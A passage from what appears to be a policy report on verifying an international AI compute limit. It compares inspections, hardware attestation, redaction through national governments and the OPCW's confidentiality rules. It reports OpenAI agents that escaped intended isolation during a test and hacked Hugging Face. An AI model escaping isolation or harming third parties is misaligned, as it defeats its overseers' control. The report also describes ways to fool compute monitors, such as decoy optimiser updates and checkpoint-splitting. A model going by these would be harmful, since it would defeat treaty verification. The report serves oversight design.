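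Inspectors would also have to see the chips, which are in the same building as other secrets. Nuclear inspections handle this problem through managed access. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access, a state can ask for arrangements that protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information" during a visit. The OPCW annex lets a government identify equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The two sides can also agree in advance which areas inspectors may enter and which instruments they may use. A data centre operator could cover screens and hide customers' names while inspectors counted chips and read the meters.

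Nuclear safeguards sometimes go further and keep inspectors out of part of a plant. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat explain that a country can require the IAEA to set up a separate accounting area, or "black box", around a commercially sensitive process. Inspectors normally stay outside it during routine inspections, but they can still compare the nuclear material that enters with the material that leaves.

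Computation has no such balance, because nothing that leaves a data centre shows how many operations took place inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data entering and leaving a cluster as a partial substitute. The fingerprints would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster. The paper does not try to solve the problem of undeclared chips.

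On-site retention leaves the evidence with the party being inspected. For Schedule 3 plant sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 120 hours' notice and limits inspections to 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. Inspectors may see records only if the government agrees that this would help. A chemical plant may struggle to remove every trace of a substance in five days, but a data centre operator can delete logs in minutes. AI inspectors would therefore rely heavily on hashes filed before the visit.

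Even genuine files could mislead inspectors. A cheating developer could lock away harmless code and run something else on the chips, or describe the servers doing the forbidden work as commercially sensitive. A host government could also refuse entry, leaving the registry with only a string of characters and no record to compare it with.

Stricter inspections would increase the risk to honest developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that access that helps inspectors detect hidden training also creates privacy and security concerns. A ban on taking notes offers limited protection, since an expert who reads training code may remember a valuable technique.

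### Attestation by hardware or software

With attestation, a device or program would do this checking. It would test a fact in a protected environment and release only a signed answer, for example that a run used less than 10^26 FLOP. The signature would show which device produced the answer and that nobody had changed it since. In principle this comes close to what Daley calls filterability, because the registry gets the compliance signal but not the workload. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study that models restraint between rival states, recommends investment in such technology because proving compliance to a rival would then do less harm to a state's security.

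Some of the components already exist, including confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data while the chip is working on it. A developer could supply a model and an evaluator could supply a secret test. Both would inspect the code that combines them but see only the final result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the technology usable already for some kinds of verification, but does not expect it to keep secrets from every state.

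Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics for a similar purpose, letting a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing anything else about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several research projects that apply them to AI. But producing a proof takes far more computing than the original computation, so proving an entire frontier training run is currently impractical.

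*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which special hardware would confirm that a training run met agreed requirements on compute, data, parameters and safety tests without disclosing the exact figures. Outsiders could then check that every publicly available model came from a verified run. This check would reveal a hidden run only if the developer released the resulting model.

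Experiments in 2026 concentrated on the narrower task of telling whether chips are training a model or serving customers with a finished one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from software that manages Nvidia's chips. It also considers operators who try to deceive the detector. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, and its data include training hidden within a declared customer service. These laboratory tests are still some way from producing a signed answer that two rival governments would both accept.

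*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports another experiment, which shows how an operator could defeat this kind of detector. It tested three decision rules on 200 five-minute power traces for each type of workload. Five of the workloads were not training, including a loop of unrelated calculations and a regular stream of requests to a finished model. All three rules labelled each of the five as training in at least 97% of traces.

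The rules also missed some asynchronous training, in which groups of chips do not all exchange their updates at the same time, so power use rises and falls less regularly. Two of the rules recognised it in only 59% and 47% of traces, although the third recognised it in all of them. The traces contained no background load from other work, which might make training even harder to detect in a real data centre.

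More detailed measurements might not solve the problem. A sensor on the circuit board can detect the optimiser update, the step in training that adjusts the model's parameters. But the paper describes a decoy that performs the update and discards the result. A cheating developer could run the decoy at a declared site to make a false filing look genuine, while training the real model elsewhere.

The UN board's brief acknowledges that power meters and network monitors added to existing data centres could show energy use and communication between chips, but not what the chips were computing. This is a serious gap because, from the outside, much of reinforcement learning looks like serving customers.

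A developer could evade a threshold even if the device works perfectly. It could train a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save a checkpoint and resume under a new name, so that each part stayed below 10^26. To prevent this, the device would have to record which checkpoint each run started from and add the earlier compute to the total. The developer could also divide the work among several data centres. Any computation on chips without the device would not be counted.

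Attestation can also leak information. If the registry can choose a new threshold each time it asks whether a run stayed below it, each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so eight answers would narrow a tenfold band to within about 1%. The agreement would therefore have to fix the permitted questions in advance. The detailed power readings behind an answer could reveal even more about the workload, which is a reason to keep them inside the device. Governments would then have to trust whoever built the device, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several countries would need to audit the hardware and software for hidden backdoors.

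The board found no consensus on whether hardware of this kind could work between states. Experts' views ranged from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility. The brief suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails in the meantime. A registry that opened in the next few years would therefore depend mainly on bands, sealed commitments and inspections, with attestation limited to a few narrow checks.

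## Filing through national governments that redact first

Even a short filing contains facts that a developer would rather keep from rivals. If the filing goes through the home state, a government office decides how many of those facts leave the country. The process has four steps:

1. The developer sends the full filing to the national authority and marks the parts it considers secret.
2. The authority checks the filing and decides whether to send each marked part, blur it, keep it at home or remove it.
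3. The authority sends the resulting version to the registry.
4. The authority or the developer keeps the original in case the registry has questions.

### How chemical declarations reach the OPCW

Chemical firms already file this way. Under the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from the NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, firms report on the past year by 31 January. The authority must file its own declaration with the OPCW by 31 March. Firms can leave out a plant's latitude and longitude. Those planning to work with Schedule 2 chemicals, which the convention controls more tightly than Schedule 3, need only date the activity to within three months.

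The Indian authority therefore has about 59 days to check and combine the forms. A delay that long would be awkward for AI. If the hypothetical run described earlier starts on 1 March and the registry must receive the disclosure beforehand, the developer would have to file around 1 January, when it may not have settled the model's design.

*Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares the laws that governments use to collect this information. Its definition of confidential business information covers customer lists and cost reports as well as formulas and production methods. For an AI developer, it would cover utilisation rates and launch dates as well as training code.

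The law protects such information only while its owner keeps it secret, and it does not stop a competitor from discovering it independently. A reader with lawful access to a filing might therefore break no law by working out the developer's utilisation from it, unless the registry's rules prohibited doing so.

Tanzman and Kellman suggest that firms mark their secrets to match the OPCW's labels and submit them separately. The authority does not have to accept a firm's markings, but before releasing marked material, it should let the firm object and possibly appeal to a court.

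These protections should not interfere with the government's duty to give the OPCW what the convention requires. An authority can label a required production figure confidential, which affects how the OPCW handles it, but cannot omit it.

National laws penalize both failures to declare and leaks. In 2000, Swiss law allowed fines of up to one million francs for deliberately failing to declare. British law allowed up to two years in prison for unlawful disclosure, and South African law up to ten. Tanzman and Kellman do not report how often anyone enforced these penalties, and many of the other measures in their paper are recommendations, so the paper is more useful for designing a filter than for judging how well one works.

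### How a nuclear licensee asks to withhold information

The United States has a more detailed procedure for nuclear information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, collects the information that the IAEA needs for safeguards. Under *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (10 CFR 75.13), the NRC by default passes on everything it collects under the listed reporting rules.

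A licensee can ask the commission not to send the IAEA particularly sensitive information that the licensee customarily keeps confidential. It has to make the request when it submits the information, identify the document or passage, and give its reasons in full. A request to keep a document from the public does not count as a request to keep it from the IAEA. The commission can withhold a document from the public and still send it to the IAEA.

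The commission then weighs the licensee's concerns, including its competitive position, against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets. By the same logic, a developer would have a weaker case for withholding information from a registry with strong security.

If the commission grants the request, it chooses a place where the IAEA can still readily examine the information. Where the safeguards agreements allow, a separate clause lets the commission withhold some information entirely, so that the IAEA neither receives nor examines it. This clause covers only three of the listed reporting rules and excludes those on regular accounting reports for nuclear material.

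An AI registry could treat exact chip counts in the same way. It would receive a range, and its inspectors could read the exact figure at an office in the home state. But the American example is an easy test of such a system, because the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, accepted safeguards voluntarily and can exclude activities that matter to its national security. An AI treaty that limited training would need this information even from the countries with the strongest reasons to withhold it.

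### What AI developers already file

From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States required AI developers to report current and planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. President Biden imposed this duty by executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The act bars officials from disclosing information that a company asks them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would be contrary to national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had finalised its proposal for quarterly reports.

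Individual states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

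Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. Larger developers also send regular summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Neither law lists chip numbers, training dates or exact compute as required disclosures, though New York's regulator can add requirements.

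The table compares the confidentiality terms in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from AGORA's archive of AI laws, with those in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

| Term | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who may read internal-use reports | Staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff |
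| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, even after another agency receives the report |
| Sharing with other agencies | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Weight given to trade secrets when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks | Officials may consider the risks |

Both laws also let developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

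New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The redaction clause that replaced this requirement gives no official an express right to read what a developer has removed.

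A filter for an international registry would need the earlier arrangement, because an authority cannot judge a redaction without seeing the original. In the United States, a federal office would also have to run the filter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill, but a bill that copied them would collect almost none of the information about training runs that a registry needs.

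### Why developers might prefer a national filter

A developer already has to trust its home state to some extent, and if an official there leaks a filing, prosecutors can bring charges and the developer can often sue. International staff are harder to prosecute or sue. Tanzman and Kellman note that a country could fine OPCW employees for a leak only if the organisation first waived their immunity.

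National redaction also limits what a thief could steal from the registry. If the home state keeps the exact chip count and the site address, the international database holds only a chip-count range and the country's name. The original filings still exist, but in separate national offices instead of one central database.

Governments have their own reason to collect full filings. The RAND study of rival states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, models the contest in two stages. Each state first chooses how much more closely to supervise its own AI industry than domestic policy requires. In every later period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with a deal, race openly or cheat in secret.

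The RAND study finds that without domestic oversight, rivals cannot credibly promise restraint even when both want it. A government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot prove they are keeping to a limit. RAND therefore recommends treating compute registries, licensing, facility inspections and incident reporting as part of national security.

Oversight works in this argument by making cheating easier to detect, and detection deters only if there is time left to punish the cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating brings a gain of 10 and that a state caught cheating loses 2 in each remaining period. With a 50% chance of detection and 20 periods left, the expected loss is:

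0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20

Cheating is not worthwhile in this case. With five periods left, however, the expected loss falls to 5, which is less than the gain of 10. Even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 10, equal to the gain. RAND's model is more elaborate but reaches a similar conclusion, that verification becomes less effective as states come to believe AGI is near.

The argument supports national collection much more strongly than national redaction. If the US government knows everything about its developers but removes most of it before filing, China is no better able to check American compliance than before. RAND adds that whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that transparency would harm more. Redaction could help by reducing that harm, provided that the filings still contain the facts needed to detect cheating.

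### What the home state could do with the original

Filing through a national government also exposes the developer's plans to that government. National officials would see planned dates and exact chip counts months before a release, and the intelligence services or the defence ministry might ask for this information. In a country where the government owns shares in an AI company, or has picked one as a national champion, officials could pass a competitor's plans to that company, and the competitor would struggle to prove it.

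Purpose limits reduce this risk. German law on chemical declarations, as Tanzman and Kellman describe it, allows authorities to use the data only for the purpose they received it for. The British law they describe is looser, and permits disclosure without the owner's consent for criminal investigations, import and export controls and public emergencies, among other things. Each exception may be reasonable, but together they allow far more officials to read a declaration than the few who prepare it for the OPCW.

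The number of readers can also grow after a law passes. New York's governor has launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This might help states spot dangers sooner, but a developer's report to one state could then reach officials in many others.

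Filing through national governments is riskiest for foreign companies. Tanzman and Kellman point out that countries typically give foreign owners the same legal protection as domestic ones, which helps little where domestic protection is weak. An American developer that trained a model in a data centre abroad might have to give its full filing to a host government that it trusts less than the registry.

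For other member states, the greater danger is that a government will redact a disclosure to hide a violation. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^26 FLOP and a favoured developer carries out the hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Its government could call the total a trade secret and send only the developer's name. It could also send a false total, but that would be a clear breach if inspectors found out. It could defend leaving the total out as caution.

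The registry would find it hard to tell from a blank field whether a government was being dishonest, because honest governments also have reasons to redact, such as concealing how inefficiently their companies use chips.

Even when two governments redact in good faith, they can hide a violation that neither knows about. A developer could split a training run at a checkpoint to keep each part below the limit, then complete the second part in another country. If each government removes the link to the checkpoint as a trade secret, the registry receives records of two runs that appear lawful and unrelated.

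### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

A recent dispute between AI developers and the outside groups that test their models suggests that trade secrets are difficult to separate from information about danger. A rule that lets governments remove only trade secrets may therefore be hard to apply.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might take proprietary information to rivals.

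Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information as standard practice and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position had shifted between 5 and 8 October, so these terms may change again.

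Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unintended way to communicate during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An evaluator would need to know how the agents communicated to judge whether it could happen again. That explanation could also reveal the design of OpenAI's internal systems to a competitor or a hacker.

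OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the incident. The two non-profits, which study AI risks, said that they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced their decisions about what to write and redact.

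The dispute concerns publication, and a confidential registry should need fewer redactions than a public report. But a national authority would face the same overlap, with less technical knowledge than METR and probably more sympathy for the developer. It would be unwise to let its officials remove anything they considered a trade secret without a further check.

### Limits on what a government can remove

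The simplest check is a list of fields that no government may remove. The treaty should contain the list, because a state that could renegotiate it for each filing would soon find reasons to shorten it. The division below builds on the minimum file described earlier and on the NRC's practice of keeping some documents in the United States for the IAEA to examine.

| Treatment | Information |
|---|---|
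| The state must send it | Developer's name, compute band, chip band, country, quarter, any earlier checkpoint used, safety results, hash of the full record |
| The state may keep it at home for inspectors | Exact compute and chip count, site address, exact dates, architecture, code and data |
| The state may remove it | Customers' names, prices paid for chips and power, names of ordinary staff |

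A filing can identify an earlier checkpoint by a random code that the developer assigns when it first saves the model. The registry could then add up the compute across countries without learning anything about the design. Safety results are harder to standardise. The treaty could require the name of each test, the score and a plain statement of any dangerous behaviour, while the test methods stayed in the home country.

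For anything outside the required fields, the national government should explain each redaction separately. The NRC requires a full statement of reasons at submission. This is a better model than the state AI laws, whose vaguer duty lets a developer shorten its explanation when secrecy requires. Redacted fields should also be marked so that the registry can distinguish them from fields the developer failed to complete.

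A government's reasons for redacting a filing can also reveal secrets. If it cited national security only for models intended for its armed forces, that reason would identify every military model. The government could instead send the registry a general category, such as "trade secret" or "security", and keep the full explanation with the unredacted filing.

Someone outside the government would then have to compare the original filing with the version sent abroad. This reviewer would need a security clearance to enter the home state's office. The report to the registry could be limited to whether the stated reason fits the removed text and whether any required field is missing or false. If the developer sent a hash of its full filing directly to the registry on the day it filed at home, the reviewer could also check that officials had not altered the original.

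According to the Reuters report, the developers' talks with evaluators covered a ban on working inside two companies at once and supervision by company staff. A similar ban would suit registry reviewers, and could continue for some time after each assignment. Supervision is riskier, because staff who watch a reviewer can learn which passages the reviewer finds suspicious.

Reviewers must also be able to criticise without losing access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The registry should therefore appoint and pay reviewers for fixed terms. The home state would still control security clearances, so it could block critics by refusing to clear them. The treaty could let the state reject individual candidates but require it to accept a minimum number from the registry's list.

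If the reviewer and the home state disagreed about a redaction, the home state could keep the disputed passage while the registry recorded an unresolved objection. Repeated objections would give other member states grounds to request an inspection. Reviewers could not detect a training run that the developer never reported to its government, or a false filing that the developer and the government had prepared together. To detect either, the registry would need evidence from the data centre itself.

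## Classifying filings: the chemical weapons inspectorate's system

The registry's secretariat has to store and read whatever information a home state leaves in a filing. The OPCW has done the same with declarations about commercial chemical plants since 1997. Its duties come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW (2017) sets out the working rules in a much longer Policy on Confidentiality, revised in November 2017.

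Under the policy, the government that supplies information can designate it as confidential. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, can also do so if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that government or the working of the convention. The Director-General must consider harm to companies as well as states, and any advantage a leak would give to someone else. An AI registry would need to consider that advantage too, because a leaked training method could save a rival months of work even if its inventor lost no customers.

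### Three levels of sensitivity

The OPCW gives every confidential document one of three levels, depending on how much damage a leak would do. The last column of the table lists suggested AI equivalents, based on the earlier ranking of fields by harm.

| Level | Damage from a leak | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters | Developer's name, compute band of a finished run |
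| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports, general cost information | Chip numbers, exact compute, general architecture |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples, process diagrams, site plans, lists of customers and the quantities they bought | Training code and methods, security arrangements, exact site, planned dates |

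The policy lists annual declarations as an example under all three levels because their sensitivity varies from plant to plant. Its tests don't specify a sum of money or period of time that separates "substantial" damage from "serious" damage, so two careful officials could label the same document differently. An AI registry could make its tests more precise by asking how long a fact would stay useful to a competitor.

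The level determines how staff handle a document, though they must record every access to confidential information, whatever its level. Before reading a Highly Protected document, an employee needs written authorisation for that case. Copying it normally requires a senior colleague's consent, and each copy carries a number.

Even documents without a classification level are not public. In guidance for national authorities, the OPCW (2008) says that it strictly controls unclassified declarations as standard practice. It releases nothing from a member state without that state's consent.

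A document takes the level of its most sensitive part, but staff can also label each paragraph separately. Paragraph labels would suit AI filings, since a developer's name and its planned dates need very different treatment. When staff write a report from several documents, they start with the highest level among them and must raise it if the combination is more sensitive than the sources. For example, a table combining a developer's chip count, exact dates and total compute would reveal its utilisation rate, so an analyst might have to label the table Highly Protected even if each figure came from a Protected document.

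### Who chooses the level

The government that supplies a document chooses its classification level. If the government does not choose one, the Director-General applies a provisional level and promptly consults the government. Inspectors who see sensitive information at a plant treat it as Highly Protected unless the host government tells them otherwise.

The secretariat cannot lower or raise that level without the government's written consent, even when it repeats the information in its own documents. Senior staff and other governments that have received the document can ask for a change only if they show a clear operational need, and companies have no formal say.

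Governments have little reason to choose a low level, because the secretariat does the extra work that a high level requires. Suppose a laboratory files forty reports in a month and its government marks them all Highly Protected. If three analysts need to read each report, the secretariat might have to write 120 authorisations. The OPCW policy lets governments choose the level, though they should consider the damage tests and may not use confidentiality to hide a violation. An AI registry could set a default level for each field and require a reason for any departure from it.

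A classification level also lasts indefinitely unless the home state sets an end date. That may suit a chemical process that a company uses for decades, but the planned dates of a training run lose most of their value when the model is released. Under the OPCW's rules, those dates could stay Highly Protected for years because nobody had asked the home state to release them. A default expiry date would prevent this. It could be the day of the model's release for planned dates and several years after the filing for chip numbers.

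### Why a high level does not keep other governments out

The Highly Protected level governs only how people store, copy and send a document. Who may read it depends on who needs the information. The OPCW's rules presume that other member states need the declarations, so classifying a declaration as Highly Protected does not by itself prevent other governments from reading it.

Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW annex requires the secretariat to routinely give member states the data they need to be assured that the others are complying, including the initial and annual declarations. The policy describes member states' need to know this data as unconditional and applies it at all three levels. Staff do not have to seek approval each time they send the data.

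Governments can read each other's declarations because each gave up chemical weapons on the understanding that the others would too. This access means they do not have to rely entirely on the secretariat. A government can compare its neighbours' declarations with its own intelligence and ask questions if a plant is missing.

In return, the receiving government must protect each document according to its level and use the information only in connection with its rights and obligations under the convention. The government must also explain how it handles the documents if the OPCW asks, though under the policy this explanation is expected to be little more than confirmation that its standards are adequate.

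Applied literally to AI, paragraph 2(b) would send filings to the governments that developers worry about most. Suppose an American developer files a full report on the hypothetical run in January, and the US government marks it Highly Protected. China, as a member state, would still receive the report. Chinese officials could work out the 40% utilisation rate and estimate when the model would be released.

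The treaty would forbid Chinese officials to pass any of this to a Chinese developer. But an official could warn a developer in one conversation to expect a competitor's model in the summer, and the registry would have no way of knowing. American officials would have the same opportunity with Chinese filings.

### What the OPCW removes before sharing

In practice, the OPCW appears to share much less than full declarations. Its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) mentions "redacted declarations", informally called the "batch", that go out twice a year. It does not list what the secretariat removes from them.

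The best available guide is the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, which specifies what other governments can obtain on request about plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. The table compares what governments declare with what the secretariat passes on, and gives the nearest equivalent in an AI filing.

| Declared for a Schedule 2 site | Passed to other states on request? | Nearest AI equivalent |
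|---|---|---|
| Names of the site, plant and operator | Yes | Developer and cloud provider |
| Address of the site | Yes | Address of the data centre |
| Main activities, and whether the plant makes, processes or consumes the chemical | Yes | Whether the cluster trains models or serves customers |
| Identity of the chemical | Yes | General type of model |
| Production capacity | No | Number and type of chips |
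| Amounts produced, used, imported and exported | No | Total compute |
| Planned production periods | No | Start and end dates |
| Purposes and export destinations | No | Intended uses and customers |

The list for Schedule 3 sites is shorter, according to the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Unlike the Schedule 2 list, it doesn't include whether a plant produces, processes or consumes the chemical, because Schedule 3 site declarations concern production. Governments can also request lists of other chemical factories, according to another part of the text.

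The secretariat probably produces the redacted declarations by removing whatever these lists exclude. This is an inference from the treaty, not a documented practice, but it would reconcile the two annexes. Paragraph 2(b) refers to declarations "in accordance with the provisions set forth in the Verification Annex", and the policy provides for routine distribution in line with governments' requests.

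If the inference is right, the chemical system withholds most of what an AI developer would want to hide from a rival government, including its capacity, output and schedule. The main exception is the site's address, which ranked near the top of the AI fields. The link between a data centre and a particular training run is more sensitive than a chemical plant's address, which is rarely secret.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not cap how much of a Schedule 2 chemical a company can make for peaceful purposes, so other governments can learn something useful from the names and locations of plants even when the tonnage is redacted. Under an AI treaty that banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, however, the amount of compute would determine whether a run was legal. A government that received a filing without any compute figure could not judge compliance and would have to trust the secretariat.

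If a plant made Schedule 2 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946, the convention also lets other governments request its capacity, the quantities made for weapons and the dates of production. An AI treaty could similarly let governments see more about a training run that had broken a limit than about a lawful one.

### Rules for the secretariat's staff

OPCW employees do not have the same presumed need to know as governments, and the organisation's policy gives nobody access because of rank alone. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs. The organisation also records who has read each document, with the date and time. An oversight office separate from the staff who run the system audits it.

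The OPCW must notify a country's government at least 30 days before an employee receives clearance to read confidential information about that country. This gives the government time to raise a concern, though its consent is not required.

Because of this delay, an AI registry would need to clear analysts in advance for every country with large developers. If the filing for the hypothetical run arrived on 1 February and the secretariat notified the home state that day, a newly assigned analyst could not read it until 3 March, two days after training began. Most filings would come from the United States and China, so those governments would learn the names of nearly all the important analysts.

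OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave and sets no end date, so this duty appears to outlast the agreement. The Director-General can discipline those who break the rules, but the annex exempts the organisation from liability.

Five years would outlast most AI secrets, by the rough estimates given earlier. But the agreements restrict what former staff disclose, not where they work. A former chemical inspector can choose from a large industry, while an AI analyst's most attractive offers would probably come from the few developers that compete with the companies whose filings the analyst has read. A new employer could benefit from the analyst's knowledge of which methods work without asking for documents. An AI registry would probably need a waiting period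 before staff could take such jobs.

### The Secure Information Exchange system

The OPCW also has to move confidential documents between its headquarters and national capitals. Its *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) explains that governments and the secretariat could previously exchange classified information only by physical means. Under the 2008 guidance, an accredited official made an appointment and delivered the document to a particular room at headquarters. Two employees checked the official's identity card and signed for the delivery. The guidance asked governments not to send classified documents by post, courier, email or fax.

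The electronic system replaces the journey with an encrypted transfer. Each government can name up to four users, and the system logs everything they do. Terms introduced in May 2025 allow users to receive documents classified up to Highly Protected. These documents can include information about states that have not registered for the system.

The table combines figures from the 2017, 2025 and 2026 editions of the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System*.

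| Date | Registered states | Active users | Annual declarations on past activities sent through the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 44 | 73 | 33 |
| April 2025 | 67 | 124 | 40 of 77 |
| April 2026 | 69 | 137 | 42 of 72 |

Governments have been slow to adopt electronic filing. Almost twelve years after the system's launch, 30 of the 72 declarations for 2025 reached the OPCW by another route. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) confirms that governments can have an official deliver the documents instead. That option is tolerable for reports on last year's production, but a registry that needs notice before a training run should make electronic filing compulsory from the start.

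The secretariat also uses the system to send documents to states. In 2025 it sent redacted declarations to 35 states, its annual report on verification to two, and notes about transfer discrepancies to 44. Other states may have received the declarations outside the system. Each state can have up to four users, so as many as 140 people could have been able to download the same batch of declarations. The sender receives confirmation of a download, but the log does not record what a state does with its copy.

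A transfer discrepancy arises when the exporting and importing countries report different amounts for the same chemical transfer. If the two governments have also classified the information at different levels, the OPCW applies the higher level when it writes to them. AI filings would need a similar rule. If a French company trained a model in a Norwegian data centre, both governments might report the training run, and the higher level should apply to both reports.

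### How the chemical industry came to accept inspection

Chemical companies had a say in these rules before the treaty existed. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) traces their involvement to the revival of the negotiations after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war and US–Soviet relations improved. The main Western industry associations supported a ban in principle but insisted on adequate protection for confidential business information.

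Representatives of the chemical industry began to meet negotiators regularly in Geneva. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, many industry associations also offered to monitor and regulate themselves. In June 1991, the major associations gave the negotiators joint proposals for checking that factories were not producing chemical weapons.

Governments also held trial inspections to prepare for the treaty, and Greco used the results to suggest ways of protecting secrets during real ones. He thought a need-to-know rule would probably be ineffective without detailed procedures. The OPCW's later policy includes many such procedures, including numbered copies and access records.

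Greco wrote in November 1991, before governments had agreed on the final text, so his paper shows conditional support rather than final acceptance. He found that reassuring companies did not settle governments' own fears about national security. Some developing countries resisted inspections they considered too intrusive, and officials in the US administration increasingly favoured a limited right to refuse inspections requested by other states.

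Governments could cheaply copy the trial inspections for AI. Developers could submit filings for old training runs, and independent analysts could try to extract secrets from them. The results would show which fields needed a higher classification level or should be left out of the filing, before any developer had to reveal a current plan.

Winning AI developers' support would probably be harder than winning chemical companies' support was. Chemical companies in many industrialised countries already faced strict monitoring to protect health and the environment, and the chemical weapons treaty left their ordinary commercial business largely intact while banning weapons. An AI treaty with a compute limit would restrict the main product of the companies whose cooperation it needed. Better confidentiality could address their fear of leaks, but not their objection to the limit.

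### A system built for many firms

The OPCW's rules are designed for a large industry spread across many countries. India's NACWC lists 655 facilities for 2019, 574 of them plants that make chemicals outside the convention's three schedules. Information about one such plant would usually matter to only a few competitors. But each filing from the few companies that train AI models above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could reveal something about a country's position in AI.

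OPCW staff store information about plants under codes so that a reader cannot directly identify the facility. A code would do little to hide who carried out the hypothetical run, because few companies could use 100,000 chips for 90 days. A reader who knew roughly how large each company's data centres were could probably guess the name. Recording a broad range instead of the exact chip count would protect the developer better than a code would.

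Most members of an AI registry would also have less incentive to keep other countries' secrets than OPCW members do. By 21 April 2026, the OPCW had received 72 annual declarations on activities in 2025, which suggests that several dozen governments had industrial information of their own to protect. A government that leaked a neighbour's declaration would have reason to fear that its own would be leaked in return. Most members of an AI registry would have no frontier developer, so they would receive sensitive filings without sending any and would have less to lose if confidentiality broke down.

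The handling rules carry over well despite these differences. An AI registry could adopt the three levels, the access records and the rule that combined information may need a higher level, and add default levels and expiry dates to limit overuse. It should not adopt paragraph 2(b) literally, because sending full filings to every member would give rivals the information the levels are meant to protect.

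The paragraph's purpose is still sound, since governments will not accept limits for long if they cannot tell whether others are keeping to them. Most members might need only the developer's name, the country, a compute band and the secretariat's finding on whether the run was lawful. Governments that wanted to check the finding themselves would object, and the strongest objections would probably come from the United States and China, because each would have the most to fear from a hidden run by the other.

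## Keeping filings from other member states: nuclear safeguards practice

In nuclear safeguards, governments already rely on an inspectorate's findings without seeing most of the evidence. Non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty account to the IAEA for their uranium and plutonium, but other member states have no general right to read those accounts.

### The duty not to tell other states

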